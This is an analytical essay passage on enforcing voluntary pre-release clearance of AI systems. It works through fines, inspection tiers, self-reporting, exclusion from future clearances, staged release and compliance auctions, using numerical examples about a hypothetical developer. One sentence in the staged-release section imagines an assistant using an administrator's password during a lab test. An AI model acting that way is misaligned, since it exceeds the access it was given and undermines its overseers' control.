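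The threat of prison can still deter the officers of a company with no money. Polinsky and Shavell treat prison as more costly to society than a fine, because the prisoner suffers and the state has to run the prison. But if the state punishes only people at fault and always catches them, the threat deters everyone and nobody goes to prison. An authority that misses some lies and wrongly accuses some honest developers cannot count on that result.

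Courts may also refuse to impose a fine that seems out of proportion. A judge might not think that leaving one trial out of an application deserves a $123 million fine. If courts imposed a $50 million fine in 40% of proven cases but a $123 million fine in only 10%, the larger fine would deter less, because the expected penalty for a proven lie would be about $12 million instead of $20 million. Becker himself reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offending more than the severity of the punishment does.

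Large fines can also deter honest applicants, to a degree that depends on how officials save money on checking. In the earlier example, officials detected 30% of lies and wrongly accused 5% of honest developers. If they check fewer applications with the same care, wrongful accusations fall in the same proportion as detected lies, and an honest developer still expects to gain about $6.7 million. If they instead check every application less carefully, they might detect only 6% of lies and still wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers. The $123 million fine would then reduce an honest developer's expected gain to $1.3 million.

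Even with careful checks, a small company might not risk a 1% chance of a wrongful fine that would bankrupt it. Rasmusen (1995) counts false convictions and the cost of careful trials among the social costs of crime. In his model, the best penalty and the best level of care at trial sometimes jump sharply as the harm from an offence rises. An authority that wants very large fines may therefore have to pay for much more careful hearings, which would offset some of its savings on inspections.

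### Watching past offenders more closely

Some firms obey the law even when the expected fine is small. *Regulatory dealing* reports that firms complied with American environmental law much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violators it found, and those it pursued faced expected penalties well below the cost of compliance.

In 1988 Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects firms in good standing and does not fine them for a first offence. An offence moves a firm into the second group, which the regulator inspects often and fines as heavily as the law allows. A firm can return to good standing by passing inspections. Harrington assumes that firms are identical and care about future costs, that the law caps fines, and that the regulator knows what compliance costs.

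Suppose a developer must spend $3 million in each period to meet the conditions of its clearance, and the maximum fine is $8 million. Officials inspect trusted developers 10% of the time and watched developers 30% of the time. A watched developer's expected fine for not complying is $2.4 million, less than the cost of compliance. It will still comply if it values next period's money at 80% of this period's, because passing an inspection returns it to the trusted group, where it can again avoid spending the $3 million.

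In the long run, the developer spends a quarter of its time in the watched group, so it complies a quarter of the time and never pays a fine. If officials instead spread the same number of inspections evenly, they would inspect it 15% of the time. The expected fine would be $1.2 million, and the developer would never comply.

But the developer in this example breaks its conditions whenever officials trust it. A pollution regulator might accept that if it mainly wants to reduce total emissions. An authority clearing dangerous AI systems could not accept it, because one bad release by a trusted developer might do more harm than all the other releases together. To keep trusted developers honest too, the authority would have to inspect them more often or impose more severe consequences for losing its trust.

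The result also depends on Harrington's assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that it does not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. Regulators of AI developers are usually in this position. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play the firms in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, but their compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. A simple model in which people make mistakes could explain the difference.

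Regulators' figures can overstate compliance, so the puzzle may be smaller than it looks. Heyes (1998) points out that when official data count 70% of firms as compliant, this means only that inspectors did not establish a violation at those firms. *Regulatory dealing* accepts that firms comply, but suggests they do so because the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI authority might similarly overlook a late test report from a developer that promptly disclosed a serious incident. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a bargain from favouritism.

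Officials can watch a firm more closely before it has committed any offence. Garvie and Keeler find that, in most circumstances, a pollution regulator with limited powers and money devotes more of its resources to firms for which reducing pollution is expensive. An AI authority could likewise concentrate on developers that would lose the most by delaying a release to fix a problem. However, a developer that dislikes the extra attention can leave a voluntary scheme.

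### Making confession cheaper than silence

Officials can also save on inspections if offenders report themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggest setting the fine for offenders who confess slightly below the expected fine for staying silent. If the fine is $16.7 million and officials catch 30% of offenders, the expected fine for staying silent is about $5 million, so an offender would accept a certain fine of $4.9 million for confessing. The offence remains almost as unattractive as before, and officials no longer have to investigate those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit from knowing what they will pay.

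The argument assumes that offenders know they have broken the rules and that officials keep investigating those who stay silent. It also works less well for a developer that has already obtained a clearance by lying. If the developer stays silent, it has a 30% chance of losing the $10 million clearance and paying a $16.7 million fine, an expected loss of $8 million. If it confesses, it is certain to lose the $10 million clearance, so it does better to stay silent even if officials waive the whole fine.

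To get a confession, officials would have to let the developer keep more than $2 million of the clearance's value, perhaps by leaving the clearance in force during repairs to the system. The IRS similarly lets a company keep its tax agreement after an honest mistake. Offering the same concession to deliberate liars would make the original lie more attractive, since they could expect to keep some of the clearance's value.

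*Truth or Consequences* (1999), John Livernois and C. J. McKenna's study of firms that report their own pollution, shows that lowering the fine for a violation can increase compliance. This works only if the regulator can order a firm to correct any violation it reports and can separately punish a false report.

Suppose a safeguard fails at Larkfield and costs $4 million to repair. Officials have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden failure. If they discover it, they order the repair and fine Larkfield $10 million for concealment. If there is no fine for the failure itself, reporting it costs $4 million and hiding it costs $4.2 million on average, so Larkfield reports it and makes the repair. If officials add a $1 million fine for any failure, reported or discovered, reporting costs $5 million and hiding costs $4.5 million on average. Larkfield then hides the failure and makes the repair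 only if officials discover it, which happens 30% of the time.

But the lower fine also reduces what a failure costs Larkfield, from $4.5 million to $4 million, so Larkfield has slightly less reason to prevent one. Whether safety improves overall depends on how many more failures occur and how many more repairs follow. In a voluntary scheme, officials may also lack the power to order a repair.

### Giving weaker applicants a chance

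Some benefits of pre-clearance are scarce, such as places in a sandbox. Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk study how to award such prizes in *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017). Every applicant wants the prize, only that applicant knows how much society would gain if it won, and officials cannot charge for entry. After awarding the prize, officials learn whether the winner told the truth, but they can take back only part of the prize's value.

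If officials can take back only part of what a liar gains, they must give applicants that admit a weakness some chance of a place. Suppose the strongest applicants for a sandbox have a 50% chance of a place, and officials can take away 60% of a liar's benefit. A weak applicant that lies then has a 50% chance of keeping 40% of the benefit, worth the same as a 20% chance of the full benefit. It will tell the truth only if honest weak applicants have at least a 20% chance of a place.

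When there are many applicants, the best method in the model is to shortlist everyone above a threshold, add a random share of those below it, and pick the winner at random from the list. When there are few, the applicant with the highest claim wins, but officials treat all claims above a certain level as equal, and do the same for all claims below a lower one.

The method relies on officials always learning the truth about the winner. If they learned it only half the time, an honest weak applicant in the example would need a 35% chance of a place. Officials can watch the systems in a supervised trial, so admitting some weaker ones may be a reasonable way to get honest applications. But it would make no sense to clear some dangerous models for public release to remove their developers' reason to lie.

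### The value of future clearances

A developer that releases models regularly also has future clearances to lose. In the earlier example, with *B* = 10, *c* = 2, *k* = 0, *p* = 0.3 and no fine, a developer with a risky model expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 million dollars from one lie, ignoring false alarms.

Now suppose that the authority permanently excludes any developer it catches. Let *s* be the share of the developer's models that are safe and *δ* the value it places on a benefit at the next release compared with the same benefit now. An honest developer earns *B* − *c* = 8 from each safe model and nothing from a risky one, because it does not apply. Its future clearances are therefore worth

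*s*(*B* − *c*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

If 75% of the developer's models are safe and *δ* is 0.8, its future clearances are worth 0.75 × 8 × 4 = 24. A lie has a 30% chance of losing them, so the expected loss is 7.2. That is more than the gain of 5 from lying, so the developer does better to be honest even without a fine. If only half of its models are safe, its future clearances are worth 16 and the expected loss is 4.8, so it does better to lie.

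The threat of exclusion starts to outweigh the gain from lying when about 52% of a developer's models are safe. It therefore works best on developers that usually build safe systems. Those that often build risky ones are tempted to lie more often and lose less if they are excluded. An authority may not know which kind of developer it is dealing with, especially if the company is new.

Even when the prospect of future applications is not enough to keep a developer honest, it greatly reduces the fine an authority needs. Deterring a developer that expects to apply only once takes a fine of about 16.7. If the developer expects to return and half its models are safe, a fine of about 0.7 is enough, because the threat of exclusion also deters it. Officials who can impose only small fines therefore have reason to make repeat applications valuable, for example by offering quicker reviews to developers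 with clean records.

Exclusion can also be temporary. For the developer with 75% safe models, missing the next six releases would be enough to deter a lie, while missing five would fall slightly short. A limited suspension does less damage if officials have made a mistake.

Wrongful exclusions can undermine the scheme. For the developer whose models are safe 75% of the time, a 10% risk of wrongful and permanent exclusion with each honest application would cut the value of future clearances from 24 to about 16. The expected loss from a lie would then be about 4.8, and the developer would gain by lying. A developer that expects officials to exclude it eventually, even if it is honest, has less reason to protect its reputation.

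### Releasing a model in stages

All these arrangements assume the developer knows whether its system is safe. Fryer's two regulatory tracks also rely on the developer's judgement of the system's risk. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a case in which neither the developer nor the regulator knows what harm a system will do, and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

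In the model, making developers pay for the harm they cause does not solve the problem. A developer that expects its system to cause $5 million of harm and earn $20 million will release it even if the regulator expects $100 million of harm. A tax set in advance could correct for this difference in beliefs, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. The correct tax is lower for a pessimistic developer, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

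Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users instead. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it permits a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator relies on its own estimate of the risk, so it doesn't need to ask for the developer's.

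The size of the test depends on what the regulator can learn from it. Let *N* be the number of potential users and *κ* the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something. Let *Λ* be the expected future benefit of that information divided by the immediate net cost of letting one more person use the system. The best number of testers is

*κ*(*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the size of the test. When *α* is low, even a small test is likely to be informative.

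With a million potential users, *κ* = 100,000, *α* = 0.5 and *Λ* = 0.1, the regulator would allow 25,000 testers and have a 50% chance of learning something. An optimistic developer that ignored the harm to others might put *Λ* at 0.2 and want 100,000 testers, but the regulator's limit would hold it to 25,000 whatever it believed. In the model, this two-stage policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

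The proof assumes one developer, two periods, a reversible release, and test results that everyone sees. Guerreiro and colleagues say they are modelling honest disagreement, not strategic misrepresentation. If Larkfield hid the worst incidents from its test, the regulator would make the second decision on false information. Larkfield could also choose testers with excellent security staff, who would suffer fewer incidents than ordinary customers. The regulator's pre-test estimate of the risk may also depend on what Larkfield has told it.

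Staged release makes some of these lies harder. In a laboratory test, only Larkfield's employees might see the assistant use an administrator's password. In a trial with 25,000 outside users, many witnesses would not work for Larkfield, and officials could question them directly.

Testing and approval are compulsory in the model. Some developers limit early access without being told to, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, but a voluntary scheme would have to persuade even the most optimistic developers to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a large enough subsidy could achieve this. If Larkfield expected to earn $30 million by releasing its assistant to everyone now and $5 million from a limited test in the same period, it would need a reward of about $25 million to wait. The reward would also have to give Larkfield a reason to withdraw the assistant if the test went badly.

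### Paying for more safety than the minimum

A clearance with a pass mark gives developers no reason to do better than the mark. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making them compete. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model comply, then submits the model to the regulator. Models below the pass mark cannot go on sale. The regulator pairs the rest at random, and the developer of the more compliant model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval of a future model.

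Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Here the bid is what the developer spends on compliance, which it cannot recover. Bornstein and colleagues prove that every developer that takes part will spend more than the minimum. The best bid is

*p*ε + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p*ε is the cost of just meeting the threshold, *v* is what the premium is worth to the developer, and *F*(*z*) is the share of participants that value the premium at *z* or less.

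Suppose meeting the threshold costs $50 million, selling the model is worth $60 million to a developer, and the premium is worth $20 million. With a simple pass mark, the developer would spend $50 million and gain $10 million. In the auction, using one of the paper's assumed distributions of value, it would spend about $55.5 million and expect to gain about $15.5 million. A developer that valued the sale at $48 million would lose money under the pass mark but could profit from the auction, so the premium also attracts more developers.

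The paper assumes that more compliant models always cost more to make, and that the developer and the regulator test them on the same kind of data. To check the first assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. A measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38, so in this case more balanced data, which a developer would have to pay for, produced fairer results.

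In calculations that assumed how developers' gains would be distributed, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20% compared with a simple threshold. Because those distributions were assumed, the figures do not predict how OpenAI or Google would respond. With only a handful of frontier developers, the random pairing could match the two safest models and deny one of them the premium. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw or sharing the premium by rank.

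Submission in this auction is compulsory "by law", and the results depend on that. If the developer in the example could skip the review and still sell its model, it would keep $60 million without spending anything on compliance. A $20 million premium would not justify spending $55.5 million. A voluntary auction would need a reward that covers the cost of both reaching the threshold and exceeding it.

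The auction also does little to keep claims honest, so Bornstein and colleagues rely on audits and the threat of legal action. If a developer could fake compliance at no cost, with a 30% chance of losing everything, the premium would raise its expected gain by up to $14 million, but would raise an honest developer's by only about $5.5 million. A regulator that offers a premium therefore needs better checks than one that only sets a pass mark.

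### Where light penalties fail

Exclusion from future clearances kept the developer with 75% safe models honest, but only by a margin of $2.2 million. Each row after the first in this table changes one feature of that example. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Feature | Gain from one lie | Expected loss of future clearances | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 7.2 | Yes |
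| Clearance for this release is worth 20 | 12 | 7.2 | No |
| Officials detect 10% of lies | 7 | 2.4 | No |
| The scheme has a 20% chance of ending before each new release | 5 | 3.2 | No |
| Officials exclude only half of the liars they catch | 5 | 3.6 | No |

A developer gains by lying once the clearance is worth more than about 13, which is less than twice its usual value. A company about to run out of money, or one that thinks its next model will decide who leads the market, may care very little about later reviews. An authority should therefore check most carefully when a release is unusually valuable, even if the developer's record is clean.

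Developers also have less reason to protect their standing in a scheme if they expect it to disappear. A later president could end the present framework as quickly as Trump ended Biden's requirement to share safety data. A statute or long-term agreement would make the threat of exclusion more believable.

With a 10% chance of detection, future clearances would have to be worth 70 to deter a lie, compared with 24 in the example. An inspection may also find a violation without yielding enough evidence for a penalty (Heyes 1994). If officials noticed 60% of lies but could prove only half of those, the chance of a penalty would be 30%. A developer can lower that chance by keeping poor records, so an authority should treat missing records as a breach in their own right.

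The example assumes that a developer caught lying loses its current clearance. If officials discover the lie only after the developer has earned the full $10 million, it gains $8 million by lying, more than the expected loss of $7.2 million. The authority would then need to recover the benefit, as the IRS can when it revokes a tax agreement back to its first day.

Recovering money from a developer cannot undo irreversible harm. A developer weighs its own gain against its own expected loss, and even a scheme that deters most lies will let a few through. When Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a release cannot be undone, their two-stage policy reduces to a single decision, because anything the regulator learned from users would come too late. The regulator should allow the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. This could apply to a model whose weights anyone can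 download. For such a release, the regulator needs its own tests and the power to refuse, which a purely voluntary scheme does not give it.

The authority must also be willing to exclude a major developer. In the original example, a developer stays honest only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that officials would exclude it if they caught it lying. But a voluntary scheme lets officials see powerful models early. If they excluded a leading developer, they would lose early access to its models, and it could go on releasing them without review. If its systems also protected government networks, officials would have even more reason to forgive it.

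Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, argue that a regulator may gain credibility with all firms by making an example of one. An AI authority oversees only a few leading developers, so punishing any of them this way would have serious drawbacks. If it punished a start-up instead, the largest companies might conclude that the rule did not apply to them.

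A smaller penalty that officials would be willing to use may deter more than permanent exclusion. The authority could announce in advance that a developer caught lying would lose legal protection and quick reviews for its next six releases but could still submit models for testing. Officials would keep their access as long as the developer kept submitting models. They could encourage this by shortening the suspension for each honest submission, though each reduction would also weaken the penalty for the original lie.
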